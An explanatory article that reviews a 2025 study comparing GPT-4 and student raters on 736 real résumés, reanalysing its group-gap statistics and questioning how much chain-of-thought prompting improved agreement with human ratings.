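# Chain-of-thought prompting and group bias in résumé ratings by language models and human raters

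## Résumé ratings, prompts and group gaps: what is being compared

In résumé screening, an employer reads applications against a job description and decides which applicants advance. Employers increasingly use large language models for part of this reading. These are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Their use raises doubts about whether the ratings are good and whether they favour some demographic groups. Many users tell the model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its rating, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. They do this mainly to get better ratings, though some also hope for fairer ones.

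Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human raters on 736 résumés from real job applicants. They conclude in their abstract that techniques such as chain-of-thought improve the quality of the model's ratings, and that the model's scores do not show larger group differences than human scores. Neither finding supports the claim that chain-of-thought makes a model's ratings fairer.

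There are three separate questions here: whether models show smaller group gaps than people, whether chain-of-thought improves ratings, and whether it shrinks the gaps. Vaishampayan and colleagues measured group gaps only in the ratings that GPT-4 gave without chain-of-thought. They tried chain-of-thought on 198 of the résumés but checked those ratings for agreement with the human raters rather than for group gaps, so their study provides no evidence on whether chain-of-thought shrinks the gaps.

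### How a model rates a résumé

The employer's software extracts the text of the résumé and sends it to the model with the job description and a written instruction (the prompt). The model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, including what it has already written, and picks one. It produces the rating the same way, without a fixed scoring formula, so a rating of 4 is a token that was likely at that point in the text. The software then extracts the rating from the reply and uses it to rank applicants or to drop those below a cut-off.

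A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore with the temperature set to zero. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same average score, 69.44 out of 100, in each of ten runs. Vaishampayan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which leaves some randomness, and took their ratings from a single run.

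### The same task under different prompts

Suppose a building firm wants a bookkeeper with two years' experience and knowledge of payroll software. One applicant has worked for three years as an accounts assistant at a garden centre and ran the monthly payroll for twelve staff, but the résumé doesn't mention any software. The instructions and replies below are invented.

| Prompt | Instruction | Possible reply |
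|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Rate this résumé for the job from 1 to 5. | 4 |
| Structured | Rate experience and software knowledge separately. 1 is far below the requirement, 3 meets it, 5 is far above it. Use the format "Experience: _, Software: _". | Experience: 4, Software: 2 |
| Rationale | Explain your view in two or three sentences, then rate the résumé from 1 to 5. | The applicant has more experience than the job requires and has run a payroll. The résumé names no payroll software. Rating: 3 |
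| Chain-of-thought | List the requirements. For each one, find the evidence in the résumé and decide whether it is enough. Then weigh the results and rate the résumé from 1 to 5. | Requirement: two years' experience. Evidence: three years in accounts. Enough. Requirement: payroll software. Evidence: payroll work, no software named. Doubtful. The gap is one that training could close. Rating: 3 |

A zero-shot prompt gives the model the task without worked examples. A structured prompt specifies the criteria, the scale and the output format. Rationale prompting has the model write a brief explanation before the rating, while chain-of-thought prompting has it write out the intermediate steps.

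A prompt can be both zero-shot and chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples in the prompt, but Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got large gains on arithmetic and logic problems by adding only "Let's think step by step". The prompt that Vaishampayan and colleagues call zero-shot was already partly structured. It listed four things to rate (work experience, skills, education and certifications), specified a scale from 1 to 5 and an output format, and instructed the model to be strict. One of their chain-of-thought prompts contained an example of a human rating, so it was not zero-shot.

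The order of the reply matters as much as its length. The model computes each token from the text before it, so its written reasons can influence the rating only if they come first. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had several GPT models rate sets of dialogues for faults on a scale of 1 to 10. One version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, even though the reasons were similar. For a later version of GPT-4, the averages hardly differed between the two orders (7.54 against 7.69). *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports that when the rating came first, it did not always fit the explanation.

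Putting reasons first does not always improve a model's judgments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models check answers to medical and scientific questions against set criteria. In five of eight settings, accuracy was highest when the verdict came before the critique. When the researchers used the verdicts to train other models, verdict-first also gave the best result in 12 of 16 comparisons. They suggest that a weaker model can write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a mistaken verdict.

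In the 2025 résumé study, the zero-shot prompt had GPT-4 give its ratings first and its reasons second, so it wrote the reasons after generating the scores that Vaishampayan and colleagues used to compute group gaps.

Built-in reasoning comes from a model's training, so the prompt need not ask for it. The model writes reasoning text before its reply, but users see little of that text. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, developers receive a summary or nothing, never the raw text. OpenAI bills users for reasoning tokens that it does not show them. Users can switch the reasoning off on many models, including several with public parameters, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 on the hosting service Together AI. They often cannot do so on the strongest current models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if a user tries to disable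 it, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects a reasoning effort of "none".

So a bare request for a number no longer guarantees a rating without reasoning, although according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, most of these Claude models answer easy queries directly. A researcher who wants to compare ratings with and without reasoning needs a model that still allows reasoning to be turned off. Chain-of-thought prompts have also become a little harder to use, since Anthropic warns that its models may refuse requests for their full reasoning. It still allows requests for a short explanation, which is all that rationale prompting involves.

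### Group gaps and bias

A group gap is the difference in average rating or selection rate between two demographic groups, whatever its cause. Bias is a difference in outcome that a demographic signal causes when qualifications are equal, and either can occur without the other.

The applicants in the 2025 study illustrate how a gap can arise without bias. The engineering jobs had 64 Asian and 46 White applicants, and the project manager jobs had 16 Asian and 135 White applicants. If a rater who knew nobody's race gave every engineering applicant a 4 and every project manager applicant a 3, the Asian applicants would average (64 × 4 + 16 × 3) / 80 = 3.80 across the two jobs, and the White applicants would average (46 × 4 + 135 × 3) / 181 = 3.25. This gap of more than half a point would come entirely from who applied for which job.

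A rater can also be biased when the gap between groups is zero. Suppose that the women who apply for a post are better qualified than the men, so that a fair rater would give the women 3.5 on average and the men 3.0. If the actual rater takes half a point off every woman's rating, both groups average 3.0, and comparing the averages would not reveal the bias.

Vaishampayan and colleagues carried out an observational comparison, which uses real applicants' résumés unaltered. The résumés and the mix of applicants are therefore those an employer would see. But any gap between groups may combine bias with differences in qualifications or in the jobs people apply for, and the averages alone cannot separate them. The researchers concede this in their limitations section, writing "We do not directly analyze bias". They treat group differences there as a possible sign of bias, which is more careful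 than their abstract, where they equate the two.

A paired audit is an experiment in which a researcher compares outcomes for copies of a résumé that differ only in a demographic signal, usually the name. Because the qualifications are the same, a systematic difference in outcomes is evidence of bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 paired postings through each of 14 models, following the design of an earlier field experiment with real employers. Tan and colleagues left out names. They made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest a particular ethnicity and gender.

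In a paired audit, the demographic signal has to be irrelevant to the job, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that membership of a robotics club, one of their male-coded activities, might be evidence of an applicant's skills. *PopResume* (2026) also objects that inserting a signal by hand breaks its links with the rest of the résumé. In real applicant pools, group membership is correlated with schooling, work history and choice of occupation. A paired audit removes those links on purpose, so it can detect bias but cannot predict the gap an employer would see among its own applicants.

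### Three ways to measure a gap

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two group averages in units of the spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A - 1)s_A^2 + (n_B - 1)s_B^2}{n_A + n_B - 2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation, $n$ its size, and $s_p$ the pooled standard deviation. If group A averages 3.4 and group B averages 3.0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.8, then d = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Vaishampayan and colleagues call d very small below 0.2, small from 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8. Because d depends on how widely a rater spreads the scores, a rater with the same two averages but a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups would have a d of 1.0.

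The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups are invited to the next stage. It is the usual measure in field experiments, where researchers send fictitious applications to employers and count the replies. If an employer invites 30 of 200 applicants from group A and 24 of 200 from group B, the rates are 15% and 12%, and the gap is 3 percentage points. Some researchers divide the rates instead, which gives a selection-rate ratio of 12 / 15 = 0.80.

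The win rate is used for head-to-head comparisons, in which the model is given two résumés and picks the better one. Tan and colleagues score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then average the scores. With 9 wins, 6 ties and 5 losses in 20 verdicts, the win rate is (9 + 3) / 20 = 0.60. For equally qualified candidates it should be 0.5. They present each pair twice with the positions swapped, because a model that always picked the top résumé would otherwise seem to favour whichever group was placed there. In their experiment, every variant was compared with the neutral résumé, not with another group's variant. A win rate above 0.5 may therefore mean only that the model favours résumés that list hobbies, so the group gap is the difference between one group's win rate and another's.

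Win rates need careful interpretation. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports on 41,717 paired comparisons in which a format that forced the model to choose produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. The researchers attribute this ratio to the position and format of the résumés, though it would ordinarily suggest severe discrimination.

### Why the figures do not convert

A model might always score a résumé one point higher out of 100 when it has a man's name instead of a woman's. If scores across all résumés have a standard deviation of 10, Cohen's d is 0.1, which counts as very small. But if the model also picks the higher-scoring copy in every head-to-head comparison, the win rate for men is 1.0, the maximum. The callback gap could fall almost anywhere from very small to extreme, depending on how many résumés are close enough to the cut-off for one point to change the outcome.

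The same d can produce different callback gaps and selection-rate ratios, depending on the cut-off. If two groups have bell-shaped scores and a d of 0.5, an employer who invites half of the lower-scoring group will invite about 69% of the other, a callback gap of 19 points. A stricter employer who invites only 5% of the lower-scoring group will invite about 13% of the other, a gap of 8 points. The stricter employer has the smaller callback gap but the worse selection-rate ratio, about 0.40 against 0.72.

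Tan and colleagues found the same problem with real models. Besides the head-to-head test, they had each model score the résumés one by one and counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. A model that ignored the added details would give every version the same score, so every group would reach the top every time. On a common scale from 0 to 1, without rationale prompting, the models were on average 0.20 away from the ideal in the head-to-head test and 0.70 away in the scoring test. Yet the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups was nearly the same in the two tests, at 0.065 and 0.063. The same models can look mildly or badly flawed depending on which number a researcher reports. Comparing a Cohen's d for GPT-4's ratings with an employer's callback gap also requires knowing what rating an applicant would need to get a callback from that employer.

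## GPT-4 and human raters on 736 real résumés

DiscoveredATS, a recruitment technology company, gave Vaishampayan and colleagues 35,138 résumés submitted for 79 job titles, together with the job descriptions and the applicants' race and gender. The researchers chose four titles (project manager, accountant, sales and engineer) and five openings for each, which gave them 736 résumés. The project manager and accountant jobs were in construction management, the sales jobs were in real estate, and the engineering jobs ranged from construction to software and interface design.

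Men made up 85% of applicants for project manager jobs, and women made up 71% of applicants for accountant jobs. The researchers still combined all four job titles when they computed the group gaps.

### The human raters

Eight students of computer science and psychology, four women and four men, with no professional experience of résumé screening, rated the résumés between February and April 2024. To develop the students' rating scale, the researchers first interviewed three people who had recruited for professional jobs: a project estimator in construction, a software developer and a sales executive in pharmacy. Each of the three rated ten résumés and explained the ratings.

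Four students with differing racial and gender backgrounds rated each résumé from 1 to 5, scoring work experience, skills, education and certifications separately. The average of their four ratings became the human rating. On their poster, Vaishampayan and colleagues define a 3 as meeting the minimum requirements, a 2 as not meeting them and a 4 as exceeding them, while 1 and 5 mean missing or exceeding them "vastly".

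The students agreed closely with one another, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.79. This statistic measures how often raters choose exactly the same rating, adjusted for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students met to settle how to judge each job, so part of this agreement comes from rules they worked out together.

As a further check, the three experts rated 60 of the résumés, 20 each from the project manager, sales and engineer jobs. Their ratings correlated with the students' at between 0.87 and 0.95, depending on the criterion. These correlations are very high, but the experts had taught the students the rating method, so the check confirms that the students learned it well but doesn't show whether other recruiters would have given similar ratings. It also included no accountant résumés, which made up over a quarter of the sample.

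The human ratings came from a panel of four trained students using an agreed scale. An employer is more likely to have one busy recruiter applying their own standard, and the gaps between groups in that recruiter's ratings could be larger or smaller than in the panel's.

### GPT-4's instructions

The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, to act as a "professional HR that rates resumes". For each application, they sent it a summary of the job and the text of the résumé, and it returned all four ratings in one reply. They had earlier tried the prompt three times on 50 other résumés and judged the ratings consistent, but they do not report how much the ratings varied.

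GPT-4 and the students had slightly different tasks. The students had a definition for every point on the scale, while GPT-4's prompt gave only the range, 1 to 5. The prompt also labelled the fourth criterion "certifications/extracurricular match", while the students rated certifications alone. When GPT-4 and the students disagreed, the cause could be a difference in judgment or in instructions.

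### Agreement between GPT-4 and the students

GPT-4's ratings matched the students' only loosely. The table gives the correlation for each job title, then the overall correlation and kappa.

| Criterion | Project manager | Accountant | Sales | Engineer | Overall correlation | Overall kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Skills | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
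| Education | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Certifications | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line relationship with the other set can account for. That share is about a third for work experience (0.57² = 0.32) and about an eighth for certifications. An employer who replaced the students with GPT-4 would often get a different shortlist. The researchers conclude in their abstract that human and GPT-4 ratings are not interchangeable.

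The kappas look even worse than the correlations, partly because kappa counts only exact matches, so a 3 against a 4 is as much a mismatch as a 1 against a 5. If GPT-4 always rated one point below the students, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but kappa would be zero or lower. The average of four students' ratings is also often a fraction such as 3.25, which GPT-4's whole numbers cannot match. The researchers do not explain how they rounded the averages, so the correlations are the safer guide.

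*Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) also found consistently significant differences between résumé ratings from Claude, GPT and Gemini models and those from three recruitment experts. Agreement can be much higher when the human raters don't work independently. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), recruiters saw the screening system's prediction before recording their values, which matched those of an OpenAI model in 924 of 927 cases. The students in the 2025 study rated résumés without seeing GPT-4's answers, so the low correlations between their ratings and GPT-4's are more informative than that near-perfect match.

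### Why they disagreed

Vaishampayan and colleagues read the 595 instances in which GPT-4 and the students gave ratings at least two points apart, along with the reasons each gave. If each instance is a separate rating, that is about a fifth of the study's 2,944 ratings (736 résumés on four criteria).

In 415 of the 595 instances, the ratings differed because GPT-4 and the students used different scoring rules. Many openings required no certifications, and when an applicant for one of these had none, the students gave a 3 because the applicant met the requirement, while GPT-4 gave a 1. Either rule is defensible when the scale is undefined, and a sentence in the prompt could have specified which to use. These mismatches were most common for certifications (170) and education (126) and rare for work experience (21), which helps explain why work experience had the highest correlation.

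In another 109 instances, GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about how much a qualification was worth. One applicant for a project manager job at a construction company held an OSHA-10 certificate, which covers construction safety. A student rated the applicant's certifications a 4. GPT-4 rated them a 2 and called the certificate unrelated to the job, which the researchers count as a mistake.

The remaining instances also look like errors by GPT-4. In 35, it misread the job requirements or the résumé. For example, it treated one job as needing only a high school diploma when the description required a bachelor's degree. In 31, it credited applicants with things their résumés did not mention. In one case, it assumed that someone with five years as a project manager must be proficient in Word and Excel, and gave a 4 for skills. In five, it overlooked certifications because the applicant had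 listed them under another heading, such as education.

By this count, most of the large disagreements came from the instructions rather than from poor reading. A better prompt might therefore improve the ratings, and the researchers next tried this with 198 of these résumés. The finding also complicates the comparison of group gaps, because two raters who follow different rules can produce different gaps even if neither considers race or gender.

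### The 20 group gaps

The researchers compared White applicants with Asian, African American, Hispanic or Latino, and multiracial applicants, and men with women. These five comparisons on each of the four criteria gave 20 gaps for GPT-4 and 20 for the students. The table gives each gap as a Cohen's d with its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no gap.

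| Criterion | Groups | GPT-4 | Students | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | Asian–White | 0.33 [0.12, 0.54] | 0.77 [0.55, 0.98] | Students, no overlap |
| | African American–White | 0.49 [0.25, 0.73] | 0.54 [0.30, 0.78] | Students |
| | Hispanic/Latino–White | 0.32 [0.11, 0.53] | 0.24 [0.04, 0.45] | GPT-4 |
| | Multiracial–White | 0.45 [0.19, 0.71] | 0.43 [0.17, 0.69] | GPT-4 |
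| | Male–female | 0.36 [0.22, 0.51] | 0.14 [−0.002, 0.29] | GPT-4 |
| Skills | Asian–White | 0.14 [−0.07, 0.35] | 0.13 [−0.09, 0.34] | GPT-4 |
| | African American–White | 0.37 [0.13, 0.61] | 0.33 [0.09, 0.56] | GPT-4 |
| | Hispanic/Latino–White | 0.06 [−0.14, 0.27] | 0.08 [−0.13, 0.29] | Students |
| | Multiracial–White | 0.41 [0.15, 0.68] | 0.10 [−0.16, 0.36] | GPT-4 |
| | Male–female | 0.13 [−0.01, 0.28] | 0.00 [−0.14, 0.15] | GPT-4 |
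| Education | Asian–White | 0.33 [0.12, 0.54] | 0.35 [0.13, 0.56] | Students |
| | African American–White | 0.08 [−0.16, 0.32] | 0.37 [0.14, 0.61] | Students |
| | Hispanic/Latino–White | 0.28 [0.07, 0.49] | 0.08 [−0.12, 0.29] | GPT-4 |
| | Multiracial–White | 0.06 [−0.19, 0.32] | 0.29 [0.03, 0.55] | Students |
| | Male–female | 0.03 [−0.11, 0.18] | 0.14 [−0.01, 0.28] | Students |
| Certifications | Asian–White | 0.13 [−0.08, 0.34] | 0.56 [0.35, 0.78] | Students, no overlap |
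| | African American–White | 0.22 [−0.01, 0.46] | 0.15 [−0.08, 0.39] | GPT-4 |
| | Hispanic/Latino–White | 0.12 [−0.08, 0.33] | 0.28 [0.07, 0.49] | Students |
| | Multiracial–White | 0.04 [−0.22, 0.30] | 0.04 [−0.22, 0.30] | GPT-4, by 0.005 |
| | Male–female | 0.38 [0.24, 0.53] | 0.03 [−0.12, 0.17] | GPT-4, no overlap |

GPT-4 had the larger gap in 11 comparisons and the students in nine. The researchers base their conclusion on the three comparisons in which the intervals do not overlap. The students had the larger gap in two of these, both between Asian and White applicants, and GPT-4 had the larger gap in the third, between men and women.

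They do not average the gaps, but the table makes it easy to do so. The mean of the 20 is 0.24 for GPT-4 and 0.25 for the students, which is practically the same. (Neither figure should be compared with zero. Because every gap counts as positive, chance alone would produce a mean of about 0.09 in groups of this size.)

The equal means combine different results for race and gender. Across the 16 racial comparisons, GPT-4's average gap is 0.24 and the students' is 0.30. Across the four gender comparisons, GPT-4's is 0.23 and the students' is only 0.08. The students' racial average is larger only because of the four Asian–White comparisons. Without them, both racial averages are 0.24. The researchers claim in the abstract that GPT-4's scores do not show larger group differences than human scores. This is fair for the 20 gaps taken together but wrong for gender. In the introduction they go further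 and write that human ratings differed more than GPT-4's across both race and gender, which their table contradicts.

The researchers also report statistically significant gaps unevenly. In the text, they single out three in the students' ratings and one in GPT-4's. These are among the largest, but the researchers count a gap as significant if its interval excludes zero, and by that test their table has ten significant gaps in each set of ratings.

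### Testing the difference between the two raters

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor way to decide if two gaps differ. In *Error bars in experimental biology* (2007), Cumming, Fidler and Vaux explain that when the 95% intervals of two independent averages just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the intervals can overlap by about half the distance from an average to the end of its interval. A researcher who requires no overlap will therefore miss real differences.

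The two sets of ratings are not independent either, since GPT-4 and the students rated the same 736 résumés. If the Asian applicants in the sample happened to have unusually long careers, that would raise both raters' scores for them. Cumming and colleagues warn that separate intervals are irrelevant when comparing repeated measurements of the same group. The right method is a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two raters' scores for each applicant.

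Vaishampayan and colleagues did not run a paired test, but their published figures allow a rough version. The uncertainty of the difference between the two gaps depends on the standard error of each gap and on the correlation *r* between the two sets of ratings:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_G^2 + SE_S^2 - 2r\,SE_G\,SE_S}$$

G stands for GPT-4 and S for the students. A standard error is about half the distance from an estimate to either end of its 95% interval. For men and women on work experience, the two standard errors are 0.075 and 0.074 and the correlation is 0.57, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.069. The gaps are 0.36 and 0.14. They differ by 0.22, or 3.2 standard errors, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researchers did not count this difference because the two gaps' intervals overlap.

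Applying the same calculation to all 20 comparisons gives six significant differences. In three of them, the students had the larger gap between Asian and White applicants on work experience and on certifications, and between African American and White applicants on education. In the other three, GPT-4 had the larger gap between men and women on work experience and on certifications, and between multiracial and White applicants on skills. The researchers counted only three differences, two in one direction and one in the other.

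With 20 comparisons, one such result would be likely by chance. Only the two Asian–White differences and the two gender differences pass a stricter threshold that allows for this (about 3.0 standard errors), and the gender difference on work experience barely passes. An exact test would need the individual ratings. The students had larger gaps between Asian and White applicants, but GPT-4 had larger gaps between men and women, so these figures don't suggest that GPT-4 had smaller gaps overall.

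### Which group scored higher?

All 40 values of Cohen's d in the study are positive, probably because the researchers dropped the signs, which normally show which group had the higher average. If the signs were kept and White applicants' averages were subtracted from those of other groups, both raters scored every minority group above White applicants on every criterion, and men above women. The researchers never state which group scored higher in any comparison.

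The students' gap of 0.77 on work experience could reflect higher ratings for either Asian or White applicants, so a larger gap is not necessarily worse for minority applicants. The researchers write that the gap underlines "the inherent biases of humans", but they don't say which group the supposed bias favoured.

The missing signs also affect the comparison between the raters. On skills, the gap between Hispanic and White applicants is 0.06 for GPT-4 and 0.08 for the students, so the raters differed by only 0.02 if they favoured the same group, but by 0.14 if they favoured opposite groups. The six significant differences above would still be significant if the raters favoured opposite groups, since that could only make them larger, but we could then no longer tell from the table which rater treated a particular group more generously.

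### Four jobs in one average

Of the Asian applicants, 56% applied for engineering jobs, compared with 14% of the White applicants. More than half of the African American applicants (47 of 89) applied for accountant jobs, compared with about a fifth of the White applicants. Most of the women (77%) applied for accounting or sales jobs, compared with 28% of the men.

Pooling jobs can create a gap without bias, as in the earlier example of engineers and project managers, and the effect here could be large. If engineering applicants scored one standard deviation higher on work experience than everyone else, and Asian and White applicants for the same job scored equally, the pooled Asian–White gap would still be about 0.4, which is larger than GPT-4's gap on work experience and more than half the students' gap.

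Although both raters saw the same mix of applicants, this problem cancels out only if they also rated the jobs in the same way relative to each other. The scoring rules for certifications make that doubtful. For example, if one job requires a certificate, another does not, and no applicant has one, the students give a 2 for the first job, because the applicants miss the requirement, and a 3 for the second, because there is no requirement to miss. GPT-4 gives everyone a 1. If Asian applicants mostly apply for the second job and White applicants for the first, the students' ratings will show a large racial gap and GPT-4's will show none, although neither rater considered race. The actual gaps on certifications were 0.56 for the students and 0.13 for GPT-4, and the published figures are not enough to tell whether this mechanism explains them.

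GPT-4 and the students may have disagreed about which jobs had the stronger applicants, as well as about the applicants within each job. For certifications, the correlations within the four job titles average 0.40, but the overall figure is 0.34. For education, the average is 0.46 and the overall figure is 0.41. These drops are evidence of disagreement about the jobs if the researchers calculated the overall figures from all 736 résumés at once, which seems likely.

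The remedy is to compare applicants for the same job and then combine the results. Some groups would be very small, since only six Asian people applied for sales jobs and ten multiracial people for engineering jobs. A statistical model that estimated both an average rating for each opening and the group differences could still use all the résumés.

### Unequal qualifications and unequal noise

Even within one job, a gap could reflect real differences in experience or education. In educational testing, professional standards treat a difference in average scores as a reason to look harder for bias, but not as proof of it. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), compares criticising a test for reflecting inequality to "blaming a thermometer for global warming". That comparison assumes the instrument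 works, and the study was partly meant to find out whether GPT-4 does.

The students' ratings may also be biased, so they are not a neutral standard for judging GPT-4. If GPT-4 and the students have the same gap, both may be fair or equally biased. If their gaps differ, one rater may be biased, or the two may weigh legitimate factors differently, such as the length of a career and its relevance to the job. Vaishampayan and colleagues have good evidence that the two raters differed on some comparisons, but they cannot tell which was closer to the truth.

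Averaging creates a further imbalance. A single rating contains some random error, and random error widens the spread of scores without changing the average difference between groups. Since Cohen's d divides by the spread, noisier ratings have a smaller d. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive the size of this effect for groups such as men and women:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

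Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. Averaging four students' ratings reduces random error, so the d calculated from the average is closer to the true value than one student's d would be. GPT-4 rated each résumé once, at a temperature that leaves some randomness, so error has probably shrunk its d more than the students' d.

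A rough correction is possible if the students' kappa of 0.79 can stand in for the reliability of a single student. A four-student average would then have a reliability of about 0.94, and a typical single student would have a mean gap of about 0.23 instead of 0.25. GPT-4's mean, from single ratings, was 0.24. The adjustment is small, but so was the original difference. The size of the adjustment also depends on the students having similar leanings. If some favoured one group and some another, averaging their ratings would hide gaps that an employer with a single recruiter would see.

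### The researchers' caveats and the earlier findings of bias

Vaishampayan and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tested one model on a few occupations, and all their raters were students at one university. They accept that, because they did not alter the résumés, they can draw only limited conclusions about whether an applicant's group caused a rating. They had no separate comparison for Native American applicants, and the data recorded gender only as male or female. They do not discuss the missing signs, the pooling of jobs or the lack of a paired test.

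They also argue that their results do not contradict earlier name-swapping audits, which found that GPT models favoured some groups, and they suggest several reasons for the difference. Their study was observational, while the earlier ones manipulated names. They asked GPT-4 to rate résumés on four specific criteria, which they think should leave less room for a name to matter than a broad question about willingness to hire. The earlier studies also used an older model, GPT-3.5.

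These explanations are reasonable, but their data can't test them, because they had no condition with altered names or a vaguer question, and no second model. Gao and colleagues' results with swapped names give some support to the guess about model versions. The gender gap they measured was 1.9 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.9 points in the opposite direction for GPT-4o mini and 0.1 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The change of study type is probably the more important reason, because an observational comparison cannot isolate the effect of a name. We therefore can't tell from a similar gap in the students' ratings how much of GPT-4's gap the names caused.

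The study is hard for others to rerun because ethics rules prevent the researchers from sharing the résumés, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as GPT-4 Turbo's API shutdown date. But a better analysis would need only the 736 GPT-4 ratings, the students' ratings, and each applicant's job and group. Those data would be enough for a paired test within each opening, with the signs restored.

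## What chain-of-thought changed in the GPT-4 study

Vaishampayan and colleagues tested whether better instructions would bring GPT-4's ratings closer to the students'. They took 198 résumés on which GPT-4 and the students had differed by at least two points, and had GPT-4 rate them again under three new prompts. The first was a structured prompt, which they call task-based, that set out the task, the scoring criteria and the output format. The second was a chain-of-thought version that divided the work into four steps. The third kept the steps and added an example of a human rating.

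The paper prints only the zero-shot prompt. If the chain-of-thought prompts also asked for the ratings before the reasons, GPT-4 wrote its reasons too late for them to influence the ratings.

The table compares each prompt's ratings with the students'. Exact matches, counted out of 198, are cases where GPT-4 and the students gave the same rating.

| Measure | Criterion | Zero-shot | Structured | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought with example |
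|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | Certifications | 34 | 108 | 119 | 122 |
| | Education | 62 | 102 | 110 | 88 |
| | Skills | 42 | 47 | 45 | 57 |
| | Work experience | 65 | 70 | 60 | 68 |
| Correlation | Certifications | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| | Education | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| | Skills | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| | Work experience | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Kappa | Certifications | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
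| | Education | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | Skills | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| | Work experience | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

### Most of the gain came before the steps

Each prompt produced 792 ratings (198 résumés on four criteria). The number that matched the students' ratings was 203 with the zero-shot prompt, 327 with the structured prompt, 334 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 335 with the version that included an example. Stating the criteria therefore added 124 matches, the four steps added seven and the example added one.

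The steps increased matches by 11 on certifications and eight on education, but reduced them by two on skills and ten on work experience. On work experience, chain-of-thought produced fewer matches than the original zero-shot prompt, and kappa fell from 0.07 to 0.03. The researchers acknowledge the poorer result for work experience when they describe the rating distributions, but then write that correlation and kappa improved on every criterion, which is wrong for kappa on work experience.

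These losses could be due to chance, since GPT-4 rated each résumé only once per prompt. Suppose that on work experience, 25 résumés matched only under the structured prompt and 15 only under chain-of-thought. The difference of ten matches would have a standard error of about six, so it would be too small to rule out chance. The gain of 11 matches on certifications could also be due to chance.

The correlations also show little benefit from the steps but a larger one from the example. Averaged over the four criteria, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.33 with the structured prompt, to 0.36 with the steps and to 0.49 with the example. The example may have shown GPT-4 how the students used their scale, which the steps alone could not do.

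On education, the example raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.61 while exact matches fell from 110 to 88. This can happen if GPT-4 ranks the applicants more as the students do but becomes stricter or more lenient overall. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared 12 models that graded 977 Brazilian student essays. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Such a difference matters if an employer rejects everybody rated below a 3, though not if the employer only ranks applicants.

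Other work supports the finding that written reasoning adds little once a prompt states clear criteria. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers to many kinds of tasks, with and without chain-of-thought. When the prompt included scoring criteria and a reference answer, the correlation with human scores was 0.664 without reasoning and 0.666 with it. When they removed both, it was 0.422 without reasoning and 0.487 with it, so reasoning made up for only a small part of the missing guidance.

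The résumé study's figures support the claim that prompt engineering improved GPT-4's ratings, if "improved" means that they agreed more closely with the students' ratings. The figures provide little evidence that the chain-of-thought steps caused this.

### Why disagreements shrink on a second try

The comparison with the zero-shot prompt has a weakness because the researchers chose the 198 résumés for their large disagreements. Some of those disagreements will have come from chance variation in GPT-4's single run, and rerunning the same prompt would remove many of them. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

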